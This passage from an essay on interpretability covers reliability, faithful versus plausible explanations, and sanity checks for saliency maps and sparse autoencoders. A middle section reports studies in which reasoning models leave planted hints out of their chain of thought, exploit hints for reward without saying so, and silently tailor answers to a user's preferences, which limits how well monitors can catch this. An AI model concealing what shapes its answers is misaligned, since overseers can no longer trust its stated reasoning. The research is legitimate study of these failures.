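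Will Fleisher applies this idea to explainable AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had objected that explanations of black-box models must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model. Fleisher replies, in effect, that every idealised model in science is also wrong somewhere, so inaccuracy alone is not a reason to reject an explanation.

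In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan instead examines how a model can help people understand the world. She argues that opacity is less of an obstacle than "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Dermatologists already have good evidence linking a mole's appearance to skin cancer, so a classifier that uses appearance can contribute to understanding even if its inner workings remain obscure.

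Understanding of this kind doesn't support a claim of reliability by itself. Engineers can use the ideal gas law safely because they know where it fails, such as at high pressure, and roughly how badly. Schuster and Boge quote Anders Søgaard's description of the equivalent problem for networks, which is to minimise a weighted sum of the simplified account's errors and its size. In symbols, this is

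$$D(f,g)+\lambda\,|g|,$$

where $f$ is the network, $g$ the simplified account, $D$ the discrepancy between them, $|g|$ the length of the account and $\lambda$ the weight given to brevity. If $D$ is an average over some set of inputs, it can be small while the account is badly wrong about a few of them. Say that the account is "cloudy lung, therefore pneumonia", and that it agrees with the network on 980 of 1,000 films. The other 20 might be a random scattering. They might also be the 20 patients who have a pacemaker, and the network might misdiagnose every one of them. For a claim about average accuracy this makes little difference, but it would ruin a claim that the model works for every group of patients.

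A much rougher account is enough to argue that a model is unreliable. If the account shows that the model depends on the marker, that is evidence against the model's reliability even if the rest of the account is wrong.

### The argument that reliability needs interpretability

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that no assessment of a model's reliability is plausible unless the model is interpretable. His reasoning can be set out in five premises.

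1. Judging a model's reliability means estimating how far its predictions may be wrong.
2. Data alone cannot yield that estimate, because infinitely many models fit any finite record and they disagree about the next case.
3. The estimate therefore depends on a choice of which alternative models to take seriously.
4. To make that choice well, people have to examine the assumptions behind the models.
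5. The more complex the assumptions are, the harder they are to examine, and those of a deep network are extremely complex.

It follows that the less interpretable a model is, the less plausible any assessment of its reliability will be.

If a team knows only the test score that the lung model and the marker model share, and thinks its own model could be either kind, it can predict only that its model will find between 0 and 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases at the third hospital. If the team can also rule out reliance on the marker, it can predict about 90 per cent, even though the test score is the same.

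Scorzato uses "assumptions" to mean whatever someone needs to reproduce a model's outputs. For a theory in physics, these may be a few equations and some measured constants. A computer may carry out millions of operations that nobody follows, but the equations determine the result, and physicists know that details such as the random numbers in the simulation do not matter. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules that determines how a deep network will turn out, so Scorzato counts the network's initial parameter values and its training data among its assumptions. He cites adversarial examples as evidence that small details matter, since a change too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer with more than 99 per cent confidence. He defines interpretability as the inverse of the complexity of a model's assumptions, so a model is more interpretable the more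 briefly people can state all of them in terms of things they can measure.

On this definition, tracing every step from input to output is unnecessary. Scorzato calls the demand for it "an act of desperation" in cases where nobody knows which details matter. He also notes that Woodward's framework identifies the causes of one specific output, whereas reliability concerns every output the model might produce. On his account, a saliency map for a single X-ray would therefore be weak evidence of reliability. A more useful signal would shorten the list of assumptions, for instance by showing that the diagnosis depends on four measurable features of the lung and does not change with the random seed used in training.

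Scorzato limits the argument to uses of machine learning where people cannot check each result independently, such as safety-critical systems that act in real time. Where people can check, as chemists can when a model suggests a new drug, the check provides the reliability and the model only saves time.

### The case for trusting a black box

Many people already rely on results that nobody could check step by step. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. They accept that most scientific computing is opaque to everyone, but argue that belief in its results can still be justified. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable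 machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

Durán and Formanek use four sources outside a simulation to show that it is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Verification checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world. Robustness analysis looks for a result that several differently built models share. One of their examples compares two simulations of an epidemic, one representing individual Italians and the other dividing the population into the cells of a map. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require researchers to give reasons for trusting the sources. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

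In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and insists that a good score is not enough. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that it would give a random photograph from the criminal group a higher criminality score than a random one from the other group about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently not just memorised the photographs.

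Durán still regards the network as unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it with the distance between a person's eyes. He therefore judges an algorithm by its technical performance, its fit with scientific knowledge, and whether it survives debate and replication among researchers. He also uses the example to argue against transparency, since showing which facial features produced the label "criminal" would not justify believing it.

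Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long relied on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although how it works remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than those given a placebo.

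Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether interpretability is needed. She argues that nobody has made clear what the term means, and that people want interpretability for other ends, such as detecting discrimination, which they can often achieve without it.

The bluntest version of the case comes from Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, who claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. He begins by asking what people trust the model to do. A "trust contract" specifies the kind of data the model will meet, the tasks it must perform on them and what counts as success. Trustworthiness is then the probability of success given the available evidence about behaviour,

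$$P(\text{success on the contract}\mid\mathcal{B}),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ may include test results, mathematical proofs or findings from interpretability. Anyone who can run the model on any data and any task can measure whatever the contract mentions. From this Shen concludes that running the model is sufficient, and hence that seeing inside it is not necessary.

He argues less formally that inspecting a model's internals is not sufficient. Programmers can trust a very short program after reading it, but they test longer ones, and nobody can determine the behaviour of some programs without running them. He concedes that inspection alone can be enough when the model and the contract are simple, so he claims only that people need to run the model for many real problems.

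### Which premise the dispute turns on

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that transparency only moves the problem to a second algorithm, which produces a heat map or a decision tree to make the black box transparent. A physician has no more insight into the second algorithm than into the first, so it is unclear why she should believe that its output represents what the black box does.

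The objection works against anyone who trusts a heat map merely because it looks informative. But defenders of explanation methods can apply the reliabilists' own standard. If researchers plant known shortcuts in a few hundred models and a method finds nearly all of them, with few false alarms, they have reason to rely on it even if nobody can follow its calculations. Reliabilism then gives no grounds for excluding interpretability, and a well-tested explanation method counts as another indicator of reliability. The objection also does not apply to Scorzato, who wants models with fewer assumptions and does not depend on a second algorithm to describe them.

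Reliabilists also face a difficulty when they require a model to fit scientific knowledge. Durán could reject the face classifier without looking inside it because its task had no scientific basis. Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray has an excellent scientific basis, so the lung model and the marker model look equally good by that test. They differ in whether they use the medically relevant part of the image, and someone has to check that. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a supporter of explanation methods could argue this. He also leaves open how much weight each indicator should have and what to do when they conflict.

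Shen's proof of sufficiency has a gap too, because being able to run a model on any data does not help a team that lacks the data, such as next year's X-rays. Shen recognises such cases and says that people must then infer the model's behaviour from other evidence. He also grants that interpretability can help here, because it can expose a limitation with little or no new data, and can be useful when people have not yet worked out exactly what they want from the model. In one of his examples, a classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. People who know this can predict that it will probably miss chocolate sauce in pictures without a spoon.

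Scorzato's argument is weakest, and Shen's strongest, for claims about average accuracy at a particular hospital, where the model's complexity doesn't matter. Suppose the team tests its model on a large random sample of patients from the third hospital. For a given score, the margin of error is the same whether the model has three parameters or three billion. Scorzato would reply, correctly, that this assumes future patients will resemble past ones. But that assumption is about the patients, and the team can examine it without knowing anything about the network.

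An explanation starts to matter when the patients or the equipment change, because the team must then judge whether the change is relevant, and that depends on the model. A new X-ray machine that stamps every film would ruin the marker model but leave the lung model unaffected. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity as a problem partly because it can undermine attempts to show that a medical model generalises.

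Reliabilists can answer that the team should stamp some films and check whether the model's predictions change. This is black-box testing, since it requires only running the model, but on Woodward's account it also yields an explanation. The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology. Shen himself notes that many explanation methods use black-box access to give approximate answers about what a model has learned.

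The fourth premise, that people must examine a model's assumptions to decide which alternatives to take seriously, remains in dispute. Reliabilists think that experiments and experience can eliminate the alternatives instead. They seem to be right when the serious alternatives are few and somebody has thought of them all. But an experiment on the marker doesn't test the exposure settings, and a long record of success rules out only faults that would have shown up by now. Scorzato wants a short, complete statement of what the model depends on because it would cover the alternatives that nobody had thought of. Nobody can yet write such a statement for a large network. If his argument is sound, it is a reason to doubt current estimates of such networks' reliability, but it doesn't show that the available maps, probes and circuits can remove the doubt.

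In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), who works on interpretability, says he thinks that researchers can do better. He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to explain. This is his reply to skeptics who consider networks too complex to explain. He also argues that deep causal theories have always eventually led to new techniques and products, in response to those who say that engineers need results rather than theories.

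Potts concedes much more to the sceptics on safety. In August 2025 he still had no success story to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem in its behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internal mechanisms did not help anyone foresee or fix the problem. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it fail. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

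## Faithful, plausible and correct are different properties

Doctors, judges and auditors often receive explanations of a model's answers and have to decide what to conclude from them. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to the person reading it. Correctness is a property only of the model's answers.

### Three relations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. It describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would base a legal decision on reasons the model never used. Such explanations are easy to produce. A developer can train a second program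 to imitate the justifications people have written for similar decisions, and its explanations may read well even though nothing ties them to the original model's computation.

The three properties can occur in any combination. The examples below use the lung model and the marker model, and "correct" refers to the answer for one patient.

| Faithful | Plausible | Correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
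| Yes | Yes | Yes | The lung model detects pneumonia, and the map highlights the cloudy patch it used. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The lung model mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, and the map highlights the fluid. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The marker model is right about a sick clinic patient, and the map highlights the marker. |
| Yes | No | No | The marker model calls a healthy clinic patient sick, and the map highlights the marker. |
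| No | Yes | Yes | The marker model is right about a sick clinic patient, but the map highlights the lungs. |
| No | Yes | No | The marker model calls a healthy clinic patient sick, but the map highlights a faint shadow on one lung. |
| No | No | Yes | The lung model detects pneumonia, but the map highlights the patient's shoulder. |
| No | No | No | The lung model misses a case of pneumonia, and the map highlights the patient's shoulder. |

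A doctor who has only the X-ray, the answer and the map can tell whether the map is plausible, but she may not be able to tell the four plausible cases apart. Checking the diagnosis is of limited help. If the marker model is right about a sick patient and the map highlights the lungs, a laboratory test that confirms pneumonia will also seem to confirm the map. She will then trust the model more, although she has learned nothing about how it performs without a marker.

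She also can't judge faithfulness by studying the map more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need an explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against answers that people supply. Suppose a team grades saliency maps by their overlap with the area a radiologist outlined. A map that highlights the marker would get a poor grade even though it is faithful to the marker model, so the grade measures plausibility. A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model, as comprehensiveness does.

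Designing a model to be interpretable doesn't remove the need for such tests. In some older language models, "attention" weights set how much the network drew on its internal representation of each word. A high weight didn't necessarily mean that the word was important, though many people read it that way. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains that earlier parts of the network could already have mixed information from other words into that word's representation.

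An unfaithful explanation can still be evidence that an answer is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, accept more of the right answers, and perform better. Highlighted words have an enormous likelihood ratio in favor of a correct answer, even though they don't show how the model works. But someone would have to measure whether the highlighting goes with right answers, and measure again whenever the model or the inputs changed. A faithful explanation at least gives some idea of which changes to worry about.

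Jacovi and Goldberg also think we should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. Their reason is that any simplified explanation is wrong somewhere. For example, a hospital could use a map that is dependable for adult chest X-rays even if it is unreliable for children's.

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) define plausibility roughly as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation for a prediction. They distinguish this from the user's ability to apply the model without mistakes, and from the model's agreement with what the user already knows. For example, a user could easily apply the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days, but would not believe it. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people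 on rules that a computer had learned in four subject areas, expecting to challenge the common view that people prefer short explanations. They found no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas people preferred longer ones. They relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a plainer story that it contains. The same fallacy would make the analyst's detailed account of how a model completes the sentence about Anna and Ben seem more plausible.

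### A correct model and a faithful explanation are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation of a model can't be treated as an account of the world, even if the model is always right and the explanation is entirely faithful. Scientists in many fields make this inference when they train a network to predict, say, a property of brains or molecules, explain the network, and present the result as an insight into brains or molecules.

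They write $f$ for the true function that describes the phenomenon (earlier in this discussion $f$ was the model), $h^*$ for the trained model and $g^*=E(h^*)$ for the explanation that a method $E$ produces from it. Each approximates its neighbour on the left:

$$f \;\longleftarrow\; h^* \;\longleftarrow\; g^*.$$

To check reliability, scientists compare the outputs of the model $h^*$ with the outcomes that $f$ describes. To check faithfulness, they compare $g^*$, the description of the model, with $h^*$. But they want to know what causes what in the phenomenon, and by which steps, and neither comparison uses any information about that. Even if all the outputs agreed with the outcomes and $g^*$ described the model exactly, the model might still have reached those outcomes without finding the phenomenon's structure.

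A pocket calculator can perfectly predict the answers of a girl who never makes a mistake in addition, and an engineer can give a perfectly faithful account of how the calculator works. But the calculator adds in binary, while the girl adds column by column in tens and carries the one. Improving the calculator's accuracy or the engineer's account would not reveal her method, because neither involves looking at how she adds.

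Someone who wants to learn how the girl does sums needs premises from elsewhere. Oh and Jin list independent theory about the phenomenon, evidence from comparable systems whose structure is known, empirically supported hypotheses about the mechanism, and interventions on the phenomenon itself. For the girl, these might include what her school teaches, or whether she forgets to carry when distracted during a sum. In radiology, some of these premises are already known. Doctors know that pneumonia clouds the lung, so they don't conclude from a faithful map of the lung model that the shadow causes the disease.

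Reliabilists can object that for many purposes a model only has to track the phenomenon. Oh and Jin agree about prediction, since a person may be justified in believing that the model's output is about right without knowing why. They disagree only about claims about mechanism, for which tracking is the wrong kind of support. Their reply is fair, but it implies that a reliable model would meet nearly all of a hospital's needs, as long as the hospital wants only diagnoses and its patient population stays the same.

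The difference matters again when conditions change. If the girl gets tired and starts forgetting to carry, the calculator will stop predicting her answers, and only someone who knows how she adds could have foreseen which sums she would get wrong. Conditions can also change for the marker model, and its faithful map cannot show whether the next hospital prints markers.

Oh and Jin's argument shows that reliability and faithfulness alone don't justify inferring shared structure, but it doesn't show that a model's success is no evidence of it. Accuracy in strange conditions may well be evidence of shared structure. The strength of that evidence depends on how often models with a different structure also succeed in those conditions, which is another premise that has to come from outside. Oh and Jin apply the same standard to more modest uses of explanations, arguing that scientists need some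 outside reason to think a feature the model relies on isn't merely an accident of the training data before they treat it even as a candidate hypothesis.

### Written reasoning and the hints it leaves out

People can read a language model's chain of reasoning without training, and it often resembles a careful person's reasoning. This makes it the most plausible kind of interpretability signal, and developers now rely on it to monitor their systems. Researchers usually test its faithfulness by planting a hint in a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer.

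The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a reader who took length as a sign of care would have trusted the chains that left out the hint. Training that rewarded only final answers raised these rates modestly before the improvement levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

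Both of those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The hints included a wrong answer attributed to a Stanford professor, a statement that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and a claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, though in some of these any small change to the question might have had the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The rate also varied by hint, from 79.4 per cent for unauthorised access to 35.5 per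 cent for the earlier conversation.

These results don't establish that models became more faithful in a year. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. He attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The choice of judge matters just as much. When Young replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. The keyword rules accepted any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the hint and the criterion are reported with it.

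Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought in Young's study mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero per cent. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgment. But the final answers may omit the hint simply because answers to multiple-choice questions are brief and leave most things out.

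The most recent measurements, from August 2026, concern a more realistic kind of hint. An AI agent that handles someone's email can pick up that person's opinions from the messages it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions along with evidence of a user's preference, such as a political leaning. In one scenario a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues then asked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than asking whether it mentioned the preference. Their measure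 of silent influence is

$$\text{UAR}=\text{CFR}\times(1-\text{VCR}),$$

where CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those come with a record, 30 per cent of all answers follow it silently.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. Silent influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool outputs on every model. Instructing the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed that gap in seven models and widened it in four. A second judge model gave different absolute rates but the same main pattern.

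Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps someone detect this influence. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score transcripts from eight of the models for signs of tailoring. Given the context, the reasoning and the answer, it ranked a transcript that followed the preference above one that didn't about 71 to 73 per cent of the time. The reasoning accounted for only one to two percentage points of this when the preference was in the user's message, and gave no detectable improvement when the preference came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points from the reasoning in every condition. For this task, most of the available evidence was already in the model's visible behaviour.

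Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole method. They argue that a network's computation is spread over many parts and any short account in words must leave things out, so a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In the three small models they tested, the hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the chains as unfaithful. Replacing such chains with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model and type of hint, so those chains had evidently contributed to it. They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90 per cent for one model with 16 samples, but it stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. For other types of hint, it barely rose with more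 samples.

The objection correctly warns against inferring from a missing hint that the whole chain is fabricated. It is less useful to someone who relies on the chain to judge an answer. A model that mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of its chains has an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts ($1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$), but a user normally reads only one chain. A chain can also contribute to an answer without containing the reason for it. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a bad argument for his answer, and the argument then leads the model to choose that answer. Replacing the argument with dots would change the result, but a reader of the original chain still would not know why the model had argued for that answer. If the omitted hint made the answer wrong, the reader is misled whether we call the chain unfaithful or incomplete.

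*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also reason unfaithfully on standard benchmarks, with no artificial hints added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

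### What explanations do to people who check answers

Several experiments have tested whether plausible explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If they did, the explanations' uncertain faithfulness might not matter much in practice.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people the model itself, so there was no doubt that the explanation was faithful. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear formula. Some saw the formula and its weight for each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used two features for some participants and eight for others, but the predicted prices were the same for everyone. Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the last two in the first experiment had more bathrooms than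 bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than other participants did, and people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the bad ones. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted participants from noticing which apartments were unusual. When a later experiment added a note pointing out what was unusual, the difference nearly disappeared. People who had made their own estimate before seeing the model were also better at correcting its mistakes. A faithful and intelligible explanation can therefore make errors harder to catch, at least for laypeople, if it draws attention to the model and away from the unusual features of the case.

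In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied people working on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved the joint results, but explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation that is equally convincing for right and wrong answers has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives people no reason to trust the answer more.

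Much of the medical research measures trust instead. Of seven imaging studies in the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, four found that explanations were associated with higher perceived trust. Higher trust helps only if clinicians are trusting correct answers, and checking that requires comparing their behaviour with the truth.

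Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, made that comparison at Oxford. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images in three stages, with 65 images in each. They worked first without help, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each image with images from the model's training. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The model's own error was 9.4 days. The improvement from adding explanations could easily be due to chance, and with ten participants the study could not have detected a modest benefit or harm. Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence slightly (from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale) but did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model.

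Results varied widely between participants. One agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations and 98 per cent afterwards, while another went from 97 per cent to 69. Some participants' estimates got worse. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some lost trust in the model because its explanations didn't match the way they judge age by eye. If so, these clinicians were using plausibility as a test of correctness, and it was a poor test, since the model was much more accurate than they were on average. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would find them helpful.

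## Testing the explanation measure itself

Nicolson and colleagues knew the fetal ages, so they could measure their model's error, but nobody had a list of correct explanations to compare with the model's. Researchers usually lack such a list, so they test explanation methods in other ways. They scramble a network's weights, delete the parts of an input that a method ranks highest, build networks whose workings they know in advance, or swap values inside a network and check whether its answer changes as predicted.

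### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a network ought to change if somebody destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they drew saliency maps for the image classifier Inception v3, then replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the layers nearest the output until nothing learned remained. At each stage they redrew the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. Second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

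Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produces cleaner pictures but failed. Its maps did not change, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. They compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a model, and the two looked strikingly alike. A doctor might find an outline of the lungs sensible, but an edge detector would draw the same outline for the lung model, the marker model and a network of random numbers, so the outline has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any claim about the model.

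The result for integrated gradients was less clear. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the pixel values. For a picture of a bird, the explanation still showed the bird after several stages of scrambling. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were soon unrelated to the original ones, and an analyst judging the explanation by eye would have missed this change.

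Later work cast doubt on both passes and failures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method may fail because of the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and accurate maps of the two would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

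A method may also pass the test for a bad reason. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on how far their pixels vary together, and random static does not vary with anything. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a method that ignored the network and produced new random static for every image would get close to the best possible score. They also pointed out that scrambling only the upper layers leaves the lower ones working. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. On a different test, which covered parts of the image, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients.

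Binder and colleagues' point about the lower layers can't explain why a map stays the same when every layer is random, though Yona and Greenfeld's point about the task might. Failing the test is therefore most serious when the whole network is randomized and the task requires the maps to differ. In that case, the method shouldn't be used to debug a model. Passing the test shows that the map depends on the weights or on chance, but not whether it describes the computation correctly.

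### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Researchers often grade sparse autoencoders by how easily a language model can describe their features. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words about rain". It then reads passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. If its judgments are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

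Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated these scores for Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies with random weights. The gap between trained and random models was clear for the smallest models but narrow for the largest. The scores did reflect some structure, because they fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every word with new random numbers each time it occurred. But that structure did not have to come from anything the network had learned. Words in ordinary text already form patterns, since any particular word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve enough of those patterns for an autoencoder to find.

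Heap and colleagues allow that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the little that a random network does. They also found a difference that the scores didn't show. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, at every depth. In the trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented something more abstract. An analyst looking for evidence of learned computation could therefore measure that range, although a wide range isn't proof of abstraction.

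*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language models intact and restricted the autoencoders instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. The researchers fixed one or the other at its random starting values, or let the directions move only slightly from their starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's knowledge with features.

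Training could still adjust other parts of the restricted autoencoders, so they were not entirely random. Where the directions could move, they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). This limit still left room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. Since such heavily restricted autoencoders reach 0.87, a score of 0.90 is weak evidence that trained features are meaningful, though the results do not show that they are meaningless.

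### Removing what the map highlights

Comprehensiveness, the metric calculated earlier for the marker model, can be misleading because an image with parts blacked out is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the network's score for the image falls, the network may have lost information it needs, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar image. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from about 77 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached nearly 64 per cent, so most of the useful information was still there.

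Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows.

1. Apply the explanation method to every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest attributions, say the top 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other percentages, and compare the results with those for pixels removed at random.

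If a method finds the informative pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy faster than removing random pixels. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random choice. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a map, did far better. Hooker and colleagues also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the useless features first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy soon fell anyway without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they started removing the informative features.

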